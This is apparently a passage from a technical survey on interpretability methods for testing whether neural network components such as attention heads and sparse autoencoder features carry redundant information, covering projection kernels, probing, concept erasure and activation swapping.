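The kernel ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to m for identical ones. For example, if one subspace is spanned by e₁ and e₂ and the other by e₁ and ½e₂ + (√3/2)e₃, then UᵀU′ has 1 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The angles are therefore 0° and 60°, and the kernel is 1.25.

If both subspaces take their basis vectors from one orthonormal set, the kernel is the number of basis vectors they share. Each entry of UᵀU′ is 1 if the two vectors it compares are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum of squared entries is the number of matches. For example, the subspaces spanned by {b₁, b₂, b₃} and {b₂, b₃, b₄} have a kernel of 2.

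Trained heads rarely line up this neatly. A kernel value of 16 for two 64-dimensional subspaces could mean 16 shared dimensions and 48 orthogonal ones, or 64 angles of 60° and no shared dimensions. The individual angles are therefore worth reporting along with the kernel value.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each of them averages 1/d. The part of the vector that lies in a fixed m-dimensional subspace has an expected squared length of m/d. The projection kernel adds up this squared length over the m basis vectors of the other subspace, which gives

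expected PK = m · (m/d) = m²/d

For two heads in GPT-2 small, this is 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of 64.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, also derive the variance for random subspaces:

2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

In GPT-2 small the standard deviation is only about 0.11, so a kernel of 6 would be far outside the random range. Trained heads differ from random subspaces in many ways, however, so that alone would not make it remarkable. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that even for the pairing of weights closest to random, the spread visibly differed from the formula's prediction. Other pairs of heads in the same model are a fairer baseline than random subspaces.

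The kernel also rises only slightly when two subspaces share a single direction. If two GPT-2 heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the expected kernel rises from 5.3 to 1 + 63²/767, or about 6.2. The principal angles show the shared direction much more clearly, because it reduces the smallest angle to 0°, compared with about 56° for random subspaces of this size.

### What the projection kernel finds in GPT-2 small

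Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the kernel with the Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how strongly an earlier head's output feeds a later head:

CS = ‖W′W‖_F / (‖W′‖_F · ‖W‖_F)

W is the earlier head's matrix W_O·W_V, and W′ is a matrix the later head uses to form its queries, keys or values. The score weights each direction by its singular values, whereas the kernel weights all directions equally.

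For example, suppose the earlier head writes along two directions and the later head reads along two, each pair has singular values 10 and 1, and the heads have one direction in common. The kernel is 1 regardless of which direction they share, but the Composition Score is 0.99 if they share their strong directions and 0.01 if they share their weak ones. Neither measure is always preferable, because the score can miss overlap outside the dominant directions and the kernel fully counts a direction that the head barely uses.

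The researchers computed both measures for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small:

| Pairing | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, pairs in the top 3% on either measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Output to key | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Output to value | 0.866 | 0.186 |

The measures give similar results for most pairs but differ on which pairs rank highest. Part of the drop in correlation comes from selecting pairs by their value on one measure, since those pairs usually have less extreme values on the other. This happens even when the two measures are noisy versions of the same quantity.

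The heads that the kernel ranks highly are better evidence for it. Some of its largest output-to-query values link head L8H10 (layer 8, head 10), which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, to the name mover L9H6 and the backup name movers L10H1 and L10H6. These links match connections that Wang and colleagues had found by intervening on activations. The top 20 pairs by Composition Score contain fewer heads with known roles. In a ranking test for finding such heads, the kernel scored 0.446 for output-to-query pairs, compared with 0.227 for the Composition Score. For output-to-value pairs, the kernel scored 0.289, lower than CKA computed on the weights, which scored 0.409.

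### Different signals through the same head

Since a head's weight subspace is fixed, it can't show whether the head uses the same directions on every prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the directions in use on one prompt at a time. For a head attending from one token to another, their method works as follows:

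1. Split the write of each earlier component into parts along the singular vectors of the head's query–key matrix.
2. Estimate how much each part contributes to the attention weight between the two tokens.
3. Remove parts, starting with the largest contribution, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The removed parts are the signals that caused the head to attend. Most of them involved only one singular direction, so directions that carry no signal on a given prompt can dominate a kernel computed over all 64 dimensions.

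Franco and colleagues applied the method to the name task with two orders of names. If the answer is "Mary", the sentence can open with "When Mary and John", with the correct name first, or "When John and Mary", with it second. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each order. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by surface wording instead, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

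They then compared one representative circuit from each GPT-2 cluster. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but the signals reaching the name mover L9H9 had a negative cosine similarity. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a parallel pair, and L9H9 responded to that mark. When the correct name came first, L9H9 relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

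L9H9 reads these signals, and its output does the same job under both orders. The result shows that one head can reach the same answer from different cues, but not that it writes in two different formats. It is therefore risky to call two heads copies after testing them on one template. The descriptions of the cues are less certain than the difference between the signals, because a language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

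They found a related pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, using prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused components across languages, but the signals differed enough that the circuits grouped by language within each name order.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

The overlap between one head's output and another's input measures whether the second head can read what the first writes. Redundant heads need not communicate in this way, so researchers testing for redundancy should compare the two heads' output matrices or the subspaces of their recorded outputs.

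The results for L8H10 are therefore only indirect evidence about the name movers and their backups. They suggest that both groups read the same signal, which fits the earlier finding that backups start moving names when they receive the name movers' input, but they don't show that the groups write to the same subspace. Even on the input side, two heads could read different parts of L8H10's output, with one head's queries overlapping 32 of its dimensions and the other's overlapping the remaining 32.

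Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared weights of the same type, including outputs with outputs, to test whether pairs of heads with the same role in the name task overlap more than other pairs. Averaged over queries, keys, values and outputs, a random same-role pair had a higher kernel than a random other pair 81% of the time. They conclude that heads with the same role handle similar information. The result supports the narrower claim that such heads tend to use overlapping parts of the residual stream. Because it averages four types of weight, it is also weak evidence about outputs in particular.

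The toy network shows why even complete overlap between outputs leaves content open. Each component there writes along a single line, so the kernel is either 1 or 0:

| Network | Projection kernel for two components | CKA for the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, common direction | 1 | 1 |
| Copies, orthogonal directions | 0 | 1 |
| Heuristics, common direction | 1 | 0 |
| Heuristics, orthogonal directions | 0 | 0 |

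The two measures together identify all four networks, which neither does alone.

### Feature sharding

Like heuristics, features in a trained sparse autoencoder can share a direction. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines feature sharding as two features having nearly the same decoder vector but different encoder vectors, and firing on complementary inputs. For instance, two features might write the same colour direction in different grammatical contexts.

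To search for candidates, they required a pair to meet three conditions:

- The cosine between the decoder vectors is at least 0.70.
- The cosine between the encoder vectors is at most 0.40, and at least 0.45 below the decoder cosine.
- The positions where both features fire make up at most 10% of the positions where either fires, and at most 20% of each feature's own firing positions.

"Nearly the same" somewhat overstates the similarity. A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46° and a projection kernel of 0.49 out of 1, although two random directions would be far less similar.

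For example, an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M has one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder vectors 0.21. On held-out text, the first feature fired at 316 positions and the second at 57. Both fired at only 7 positions, which is 1.9% of the positions where either fired and 12% of those where the second fired.

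Zhang and Wang then tested whether the two decoder vectors have the same effect on the model. They used 18 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", on which neither feature was active at the last token. They added each vector at that token with equal strength. The logit for "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with the first vector and 0.61 with the second. The increase was 0.47 larger than with control features matched for firing frequency. The test supports a shared effect, but only on one target word, which the researchers picked after exploratory work.

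The firing patterns are essential to the diagnosis. Zhang and Wang classified pairs with similar decoders and compared them with pairs from the same autoencoders that fired about as often but had dissimilar decoders:

| Firing pattern | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate positions | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One feature's positions mostly inside the other's | 16.1% | 1.2% |
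| Nearly the same positions | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Two features with similar decoder directions can thus be anything from near-copies to features that almost never fire together. Separate firing isn't enough either, because unrelated features usually fire separately too. In a separate sample, only 2.6% to 3.8% of pairs with similar decoders met all the conditions, including those on the encoders.

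Pairs of features with similar decoders that fire separately may still have nothing meaningful in common, so Zhang and Wang had a language model examine the texts on which the features fired. It consistently found two subclasses of one category, such as "they" and "he/she", in 13.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.3% of the controls. It was unable to assess more than half of the pairs in each group.

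Sharding may come from the autoencoder rather than the network. Zhang and Wang suggest that training an autoencoder for sparsity and against unused features can favour splitting one direction between several features. The autoencoder might therefore split a direction even if a single head writes it in both contexts. To look for sharding between heads, researchers can project each head's output onto the shared direction and check whether the two projections are large on the same inputs.

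### What crosscoders add

Training a separate autoencoder for each layer has the opposite problem. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each one can relearn the same direction if it persists in the residual stream. A crosscoder avoids this by using one set of features for several layers:

z = S(ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓᵀ · x_ℓ + b))

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ · z + c_ℓ

The encoders E_ℓ read the activations x_ℓ from every layer, and S keeps only the strongest features. Each layer has its own decoder D_ℓ, so one feature can have a different direction at each layer. Crosscoders can therefore link activations that occur on the same inputs even when their directions are orthogonal, which principal angles cannot do.

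A feature that spans many layers can arise in more than one way. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the 2024 report that introduced crosscoders found features with substantial decoder vectors at most layers and directions that drifted from one layer to the next. The report left open whether several layers build such a feature together or one layer forms it early and later layers amplify it.

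Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, show that the size of the decoder vectors can give a misleading picture of what a feature depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers in each of four language models and measured how evenly each feature spread over the layers:

coherence = (sum of the eight layer values) / (largest layer value)

The score is 1 if only one layer has a nonzero value and 8 if all eight layers have equal values. For norm coherence, a layer's value is the length of its decoder vector. For functional coherence, it is the relative change in the feature's activation when that layer's input to the crosscoder is replaced with zeros. If zeroing one layer changes a feature's activation by 80% and zeroing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the feature's functional coherence is the sum of these values divided by the largest, 1.5/0.8, or about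 1.9.

In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. However, features that persist in the residual stream could also produce this gap. If all eight layers contain the same information, the encoder needs to read only one, while the decoders still have to reconstruct it at all eight. Low functional coherence therefore doesn't show that the other layers lack the information.

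Their remedy ties the layers' weights together and hides each layer's input at random 5% of the time during training. This roughly doubled functional coherence. The increase isn't evidence of redundancy in the network, because hiding layers rewards the crosscoder for depending on several of them. Higher coherence also didn't account for the gains on six classification tasks. The tied version's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 74 to 82 across the four models without the hiding step, but only 68 to 74 with it.

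Cross-layer transcoders are a related tool. A transcoder imitates an MLP block with sparse features, and in the cross-layer version each feature can write to later layers as well as its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Gemma 2 2B. Features that did not correspond to a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder norm in later layers, compared with about half for one group of late-layer features that did. A high share is partly expected, since an early feature has many later layers to write to and only one of its own. It also doesn't show whether the later MLP blocks compute the information independently or respond to the first block's output.

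Training a crosscoder on what each component writes to the residual stream would suit the redundancy question better, because these writes exclude what the stream already contained. Demou and colleagues have not tested their method on attention and MLP outputs. In the toy network, a feature for y = +1 would have equal decoder norms for all four copies, giving a norm coherence of 4. In the heuristic version, each feature would cover one group and have a decoder for only one component, giving a norm coherence of 1. Both results would hold whether the components write along the same direction or orthogonal ones.

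Real components would be less clear-cut, and the training objective may bias the result. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that when a standard crosscoder is used to compare two models, its joint reconstruction loss favours shared features over features exclusive to one model. The same bias could make two heads look more alike than they are. As a control, researchers could shuffle which inputs go with one head's writes, then train a second crosscoder to see how many shared features appear when the heads have no common content.

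## Testing whether components carry the same information

To find out whether component B carries anything about a property that component A lacks, a researcher can train one probe on A's writes, one on B's, and one on the two writes placed end to end. On held-out inputs, B's contribution is

gain from B = accuracy on [A; B] − accuracy on A

In the copy version of the toy network, all three probes are 100% accurate, so the gain is zero. In the heuristic version, each component's own probe is 62.5% accurate. The joint probe classifies groups 1 and 2 correctly and performs at chance on the other two, so its accuracy is 50 + 25 = 75%, a gain of 12.5 points. The joint probe has separate weights for each component, so the results are the same whether the components write along a common direction or orthogonal ones.

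### Joint probing

Comparing the heuristics' separate accuracies would miss the gain, because both score 62.5%. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about layers. A layer that encodes part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous would score lower than a plain word vector, even though everything the layer encodes is new. The method compares a probe on [B; φ] with a probe on [B; 0], where B is the baseline, φ is the layer under study and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces φ.

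The gain is the reduction in the probe's cross-entropy loss, measured in bits. In ELMo, an early language model with two contextual layers above its word vectors, subtracting the word vectors' result on part of speech from each layer's gave a gain of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent gap between the layers came from information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the part missing from the word vectors persisted into much deeper layers.

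The gain can depend on which component is added to which, so it is worth computing in both directions. Suppose A writes the label on every input and B writes it only on group 1. B's information is then a subset of A's, so adding B to A leaves accuracy at 100%, while adding A to B raises it from 62.5% to 100%.

If adding B to A's probe gives no gain in accuracy, this suggests duplication only if B's own probe beats chance, since a component with no relevant information would also add nothing. A zero gain is also weak evidence if A's probe is already close to perfect. For example, if "these" always comes with a plural noun in the test sentences, probes on a head that reads the determiner and a head that reads the noun ending would both reach 100%, and combining them would not improve accuracy. To distinguish the two heads, the test set needs sentences in which only one cue is present.

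The joint probe has more weights than either single probe, so it can overfit. Pairing A's writes with B's writes from shuffled inputs shows how much the extra weights contribute alone. A linear joint probe can also miss information that exists only in the combination of A's and B's writes. For example, if y is +1 exactly when A and B write values of opposite sign, and each sign is equally common, a linear probe trained on both does no better than guessing.

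### Noise averaging

Combining two copies can also improve accuracy if each has its own noise. Suppose A and B both write y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on either component alone is Φ(1) = 84.1% accurate. A joint probe can average the two writes, which reduces the noise by a factor of √2 and raises accuracy to Φ(√2) = 92.1%. The 8-point gain looks like new information, but the second component only provides another noisy reading of the same signal.

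In a network that computes the same output every time it receives the same input, this noise is variation caused by other features of the input. A researcher can therefore average it out. One way is to write several variants of each input that keep the property and its cue but change everything else, average each component's write over the variants, and repeat the joint probe:

| Variants averaged | Noisy copies, one component | Noisy copies, both | Heuristics, one component | Heuristics, both |
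|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 16 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 62.5% | 75% |

The gain disappears for the copies and stays the same for the heuristics. These figures hold only if the noise is independent across variants and all variants keep the same cue. If some variants of a sentence mark the plural with "these" and others with the noun ending, averaging combines the two cues within each component, which makes heuristics look more like copies.

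### Which inputs fail

Error overlap uses the network's mistakes instead of a probe. The researcher ablates A, lists the inputs that the network now gets wrong, restores A, does the same for B and compares the lists. In the toy network, removing a component can cause errors on a quarter of the inputs. These are always the inputs with threshold 3.5 if the components are copies, but a different group for each component if they are heuristics.

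Guessing makes it harder to tell copies from distinct heuristics by comparing errors. Each ablation leaves the network guessing on 400 of 1,600 inputs, and it gets about 200 of those wrong. If it guesses independently after each ablation, two copies share about 100 errors, while two unrelated sets of 200 errors would share about 25. Two heuristics share none because their ablations affect different inputs. Comparing drops in the probability of the correct answer avoids this problem. Each ablation lowers that probability from 1 to 0.5 on the inputs where the network guesses. Across all inputs, the drops from the two ablations have a correlation of 1 for copies and −1/3 for heuristics.

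Shared failures can overstate how much information two components have in common, because some inputs are fragile whichever component is ablated. Suppose 20% of inputs are fragile, and each ablation independently causes errors on a random half of them. Each ablation then causes errors on 10% of all inputs, and 5% of inputs fail under both, which is five times the 1% expected by chance, even if the components share no information.

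Researchers can control for fragility by comparing only inputs on which the intact network was equally confident, but in the toy copies this control removes the whole effect. Among the inputs with threshold 3.5, each ablation causes errors on half, and the two sets of errors overlap on a quarter of the inputs, exactly the overlap expected by chance. Separate failures are therefore good evidence that components hold different information, but shared failures are only weak evidence that they hold the same information. If a backup fully replaces each ablated component, there are no failures to compare.

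### Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE

Erasure removes the directions that predict a property and then checks whether a new probe can still find it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove gender information from word vectors, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
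2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors it can't tell apart. For a yes-or-no property with weight vector p, this replaces h with h − p(p·h)/‖p‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so most of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers can't use.

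The number of rounds depends on which of several equally accurate probes training finds, so it can differ from the number of copies. Suppose a layer contains two copies of y, h = (y, y). Projecting out the direction of a probe with weights (1, 0) leaves (0, y), and the next probe reads the second copy. If the first probe has weights (1, 1), projecting out its direction leaves nothing, so one round erases both copies. If it has weights (2, 1), the remainder is (−0.2y, 0.4y), from which a new probe can still recover y perfectly.

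*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the first of these cases to explain why deleting a probe's direction rarely removes the information. Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (an alternative to attention) to track bracket depth, the parity of a string of bits, and sequences of permutations. After he removed one direction, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In the models where probes fell to chance most often, it took an average of 66 to 97 of the layer's 128 directions to get them there. Many runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions before accuracy fell to chance. In the larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 directions.

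In contrast, *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, needed at most three rounds to push accuracy below its threshold of 0.1. Neither figure is a count of copies, and later rounds may also remove neighbouring information. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found that using INLP to erase distinctions between types of verb also destroyed BERT's ability to tell verbs from other parts of speech.

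Measuring how a deletion affects the running network is more informative. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the use of INLP to remove a property and record how the model's behaviour changes. On parity and permutations, Jiang found that deleting one direction removed 0 to 4.9% of the models' accuracy. Deleting the whole subspace removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The networks therefore relied on information that the single-direction ablation had left in place. On bracket depth, deleting 100 random directions was itself damaging, so the comparison is meaningful only with smaller subspaces.

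LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes far fewer directions. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. It makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Centre and whiten the activations, so that they vary equally in all directions and have no correlations between coordinates.
2. Find the part of each activation that lies in the directions correlated with the label.
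3. Undo the whitening for that part and subtract it from the original activation.

As a formula, this is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after whitening. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a probe still did better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE can't count copies either, because it never needs more than one dimension fewer than the number of classes.

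Equal averages over all inputs can also hide information within groups. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender could remain readable among nurses after erasure over all professions, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) separates global erasure from erasure within each group. This suggests a useful check for heuristics in orthogonal directions. In the toy network, LEACE removes the direction u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄. For copies, nothing is left. For heuristics, inputs from group 1 still produce

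y·(3u₁ − u₂ − u₃ − u₄)

so a probe trained only on group 1 is 100% accurate. A probe trained on all groups together learns nothing, because the four remainders average to zero.

To count how often the property can still be recovered, it is better to remove whole components than directions chosen by a probe. After each removal, the researcher retrains the probe on the sum of the remaining writes. If the components are copies, the probe's accuracy stays at 100% until the last one is removed, then drops to 50%. If they are heuristics, it falls by 12.5 points with each removal, from 100% to 50%. The network's own accuracy couldn't distinguish the two versions because the network needed enough evidence to pass a threshold. A retrained probe can recover the property from one remaining copy, however weak, as long as the noise is small.

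### Erasing one component's directions from another

To compare components A and B, a researcher can fit the eraser on A's writes, apply it unchanged to B's writes, and train a new probe on the result. No published study appears to have run this test on pairs of components. The theorems in *LEACE* imply that, for a yes-or-no label, A's eraser removes the label from B only if the difference between B's class averages lies along the same line as the difference between A's.

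| Network | B's own probe | Joint probe on A and B | New probe on B after A's eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, common direction | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Copies, orthogonal directions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heuristics, common direction | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Heuristics, orthogonal directions | 62.5% | 75% | 62.5% |

If the label disappears from B, both components write it along the same direction, but they may do so on different inputs. If the label remains, B has label information outside A's direction, but that information may be a copy of A's. Neither result therefore distinguishes copies from heuristics. B's own probe does distinguish them in this table, but only because the toy copies are perfectly accurate. Two copies of a cue that is right on 62.5% of inputs would have the same own-probe accuracy as the heuristics. The joint probe would then distinguish them, because its accuracy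 would stay at 62.5% for the copies but rise to 75% for the heuristics.

Cross-component erasure is a stricter test than direct probe transfer. If component A writes y along direction u₁ and component B writes it along both u₁ and u₃, a probe trained on A is 100% accurate on B. After an eraser fitted on A removes u₁ from B, a new probe trained on B is still 100% accurate, which reveals B's second encoding.

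The test is sensitive to small misalignments. Suppose B's class averages are four standard deviations apart, the noise is equal in all directions, and B's direction is 10° from A's. Erasing A's direction leaves 17% (sin 10°) of the separation, and a new probe's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 64%. If there were much less noise in the remaining direction, a probe could still read the label almost perfectly. The result should therefore include how far accuracy fell, as well as whether it reached chance.

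The researcher can test content more directly by erasing A's probe score from B instead of the label, since LEACE also works for continuous quantities. This removes everything for orthogonal copies, because B's write varies with A's score, but nothing for the toy heuristics, because the two never write on the same input. Two heads that reach the same label from different cues would also have correlated scores, so a successful erasure does not prove that the heads are copies.

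### Dropout probes

An edit based on a probe can fail for the same reason that deleting a probe's direction can. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation that contains two identical copies of a sentence's structure. A probe can predict the structure perfectly from the second copy alone, while the rest of the model uses only the first. If a researcher edits the activation until the probe's prediction changes, the model's output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use the information.

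The first test for redundancy used BERT and versions of it fine-tuned for other tasks. It split the 768 numbers that represent each word at layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half had about the word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. In the original model, the halves had 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while all 768 numbers together had 2.7. The sum of the halves exceeds this total by 2.1 nats, which means that much of the information is available from either half. In a version fine-tuned for question answering, the halves had 2.7 and 2.8 nats, and the total was 2.8. The halves are arbitrary slices of one layer's full state, so the result shows redundancy within the layer, not duplication between components.

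To fix this, they put a dropout layer in front of the probe to set a random share of its inputs to zero during training. With a dropout rate of 40%, a probe that relies on a single coordinate loses that coordinate's information 40% of the time. If two coordinates hold copies and the probe can use either, it loses both only 16% of the time. Training therefore favours probes that rely on all the copies.

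Tucker and colleagues trained probes to predict either each word's depth in the parse tree or the distance between pairs of words in the tree. They then used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe predicted a different parse of an ambiguous sentence. For example, "The man saw the girl and the dog" can continue with "was" or "were", depending on how the words group together. They passed the changed activations through the rest of the model.

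In the original BERT, edits made with ordinary distance probes changed the predicted verb as expected, but edits made with ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. Adding 40% dropout to the probes made the effects much larger. In the question-answering model, where earlier work had found no sign that syntax mattered, edits at layer 2 shifted predictions by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe and by about 20% with 50% dropout. Dropout made the probes less accurate, so better parsing doesn't explain the larger effects.

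Edits towards the correct parse also improved the model's answers to syntactically difficult questions. The improvement was small on the validation questions, where the best F1 score at layer 4 was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted predictions by more than 1%, even with dropout. This could mean that those models don't use syntax for the task, and it shows that dropout doesn't always produce an effect.

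The larger effects are good evidence that ordinary probes had missed encodings that the models use. They may also partly reflect larger edits to the activations. The comparisons held the probe's final loss fixed but did not control how far the activations moved, and a probe that relies on every copy of the information probably requires bigger changes. Comparing edits of equal length would settle this.

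*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) used 40% dropout for probes that guided edits and none for probes that measured accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) addresses the mismatch between probe and model by comparing the sparse autoencoder features that matter to a probe with those that matter to the model's output according to its gradients. In three cases, removing the features that mattered only to the probe left the output unchanged. However, the method can miss signal that the autoencoder doesn't capture. For a probe that detects code written to cheat its tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal.

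### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced, divides what A and B reveal about a label Y into four parts. Redundant information is available from either component, each component may have unique information, and synergistic information requires both. The parts satisfy

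I(Y; A) = redundant + unique to A

I(Y; B) = redundant + unique to B

I(Y; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

where I is mutual information. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with a label made of three independent random bits, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃. A holds Z₁, Z₂ and an encrypted version of Z₃, while B holds Z₂ and the key. Z₁ is unique to A, Z₂ is redundant, and Z₃ is synergistic because reading it requires both the encrypted bit and the key.

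A has 2 bits of information about the label, B has 1, and together they have 3. The separate amounts add up to the total, so a researcher who looked only at these sums might conclude that nothing is redundant. What the sums actually give is redundancy minus synergy:

I(Y; A) + I(Y; B) − I(Y; A, B) = redundant − synergistic

Here both are 1 bit and cancel out. The 2.1 nats in Tucker and colleagues' BERT experiment is also such a difference, so the redundancy there would be at least 2.1 nats if the estimates are accurate and no part can be negative.

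The three equations have four unknowns, so calculating the parts requires a separate definition of redundancy. For each possible value of the label, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information the two components carry about it, then average the results. For the toy copies, this correctly gives 1 bit of redundancy. Two toy heuristics carry 0.25 bits each and 0.5 bits together. Each is equally informative about y = +1 and y = −1, so the definition counts all 0.25 bits as redundant, leaving no unique information and 0.25 bits of synergy. But the heuristics never write on the same input, and a definition that compared them input by input could give each one 0.25 bits of unique information, which would also satisfy the equations.

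*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the Williams and Beer measure doesn't fully capture redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues recount an example in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026). If A and B are independent random bits and the label is the pair of them, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy even though A and B are unrelated. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 competing approaches and find no consensus. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three properties modelled on ordinary information theory, including that no part is ever negative, can't all hold at once. Reports of redundancy between components should therefore state the definition used and include the three mutual informations, which don't depend on that choice.

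*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies a related method, integrated information decomposition, to language models. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes that paper's results for pairs of attention heads. Some heads were mainly synergistic and others mainly redundant, a pattern absent in untrained networks. Ablating the synergistic heads harmed complex tasks more than ablating the redundant ones. But this method measures what the heads' current activity predicts about their later activity. Two heads could score as redundant because their activity rises and falls together, even if they write different information about a given property. The scores therefore don't show whether the heads duplicate each other's encoding of that property.

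## Swapping activations between components and conditions

Swapping activations directly tests whether the rest of the network can use one write in place of another, whereas probes and erasure show only what information a component's write contains. Researchers can replace a component's write with its write on a different input, or with a different component's write on the same input.

### Interchange interventions

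In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a source input, records one activation, and inserts it at the same place while the network processes a target input. If the activation encodes the source's label and the network uses that label, the output should change to match it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

In the toy network, the source and target come from the same group but have opposite labels. We assume that the network outputs the sign of the total evidence when the magnitude of that evidence exceeds the threshold, and guesses otherwise.

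| Components swapped | Evidence for the target's label, copies | Evidence for the target's label, heuristics | IIA, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 everywhere | −4 on one group, 4 on three | 25% |
| 2 | 0 everywhere | −4 on two groups, 4 on two | 50% |
| 3 | −2 everywhere | −4 on three groups, 4 on one | 75% |
| 4 | −4 everywhere | −4 everywhere | 100% |

Average IIA therefore can't distinguish copies from heuristics, just as average accuracy after ablation couldn't, but IIA for each group can. Swapping component 1 gives an IIA of 25% in every group if the components are copies, but 100% in group 1 and 0% in the others if they are heuristics. Swapping a single copy never reverses the network's answer, because the other three copies outvote it, so at most the swap makes the network guess.

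### The substitution test

The substitution test removes component B and supplies a translated version of component A's write on the same input:

h′ = h − w_B + M·w_A

M is a linear map fitted on training inputs to turn A's writes into B's. If P is the network's performance, the result is the share of the damage that the substitute repairs:

recovered = (P with substitute − P without B) / (P intact − P without B)

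The toy network needs no map because it gives all four components equal weight. Removing component 2 lowers accuracy to 87.5% in both versions. Doubling component 1 then restores the copies to 4 units of evidence on every input and 100% accuracy. The heuristics stay at 87.5% because group 1 now has 8 units of evidence when 4 were enough, and group 2 still has none. The recovered share is 1 for copies and 0 for heuristics, regardless of which directions the components write along.

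A's output has to come from the same input. If a researcher took it from a group 1 input with the same label, it would also supply 4 units of evidence on group 2, and the heuristics would recover completely too.

The test should run in both directions, because if A writes the label on every input and B writes it only on group 1, A can replace B but B can't replace A. As with joint probing, the test set needs inputs that contain only one component's cue. If self-repair hides the damage from removing B, the substitute has nothing to recover. Holding the later components' writes fixed during the test avoids this.

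### Model stitching

Model stitching applies the same idea to whole layers. The researcher runs one network up to a chosen layer, passes the activations through a trained map and feeds the result into a layer of a second network, or into another layer of the same one. Training adjusts only the map, usually to minimise task error.

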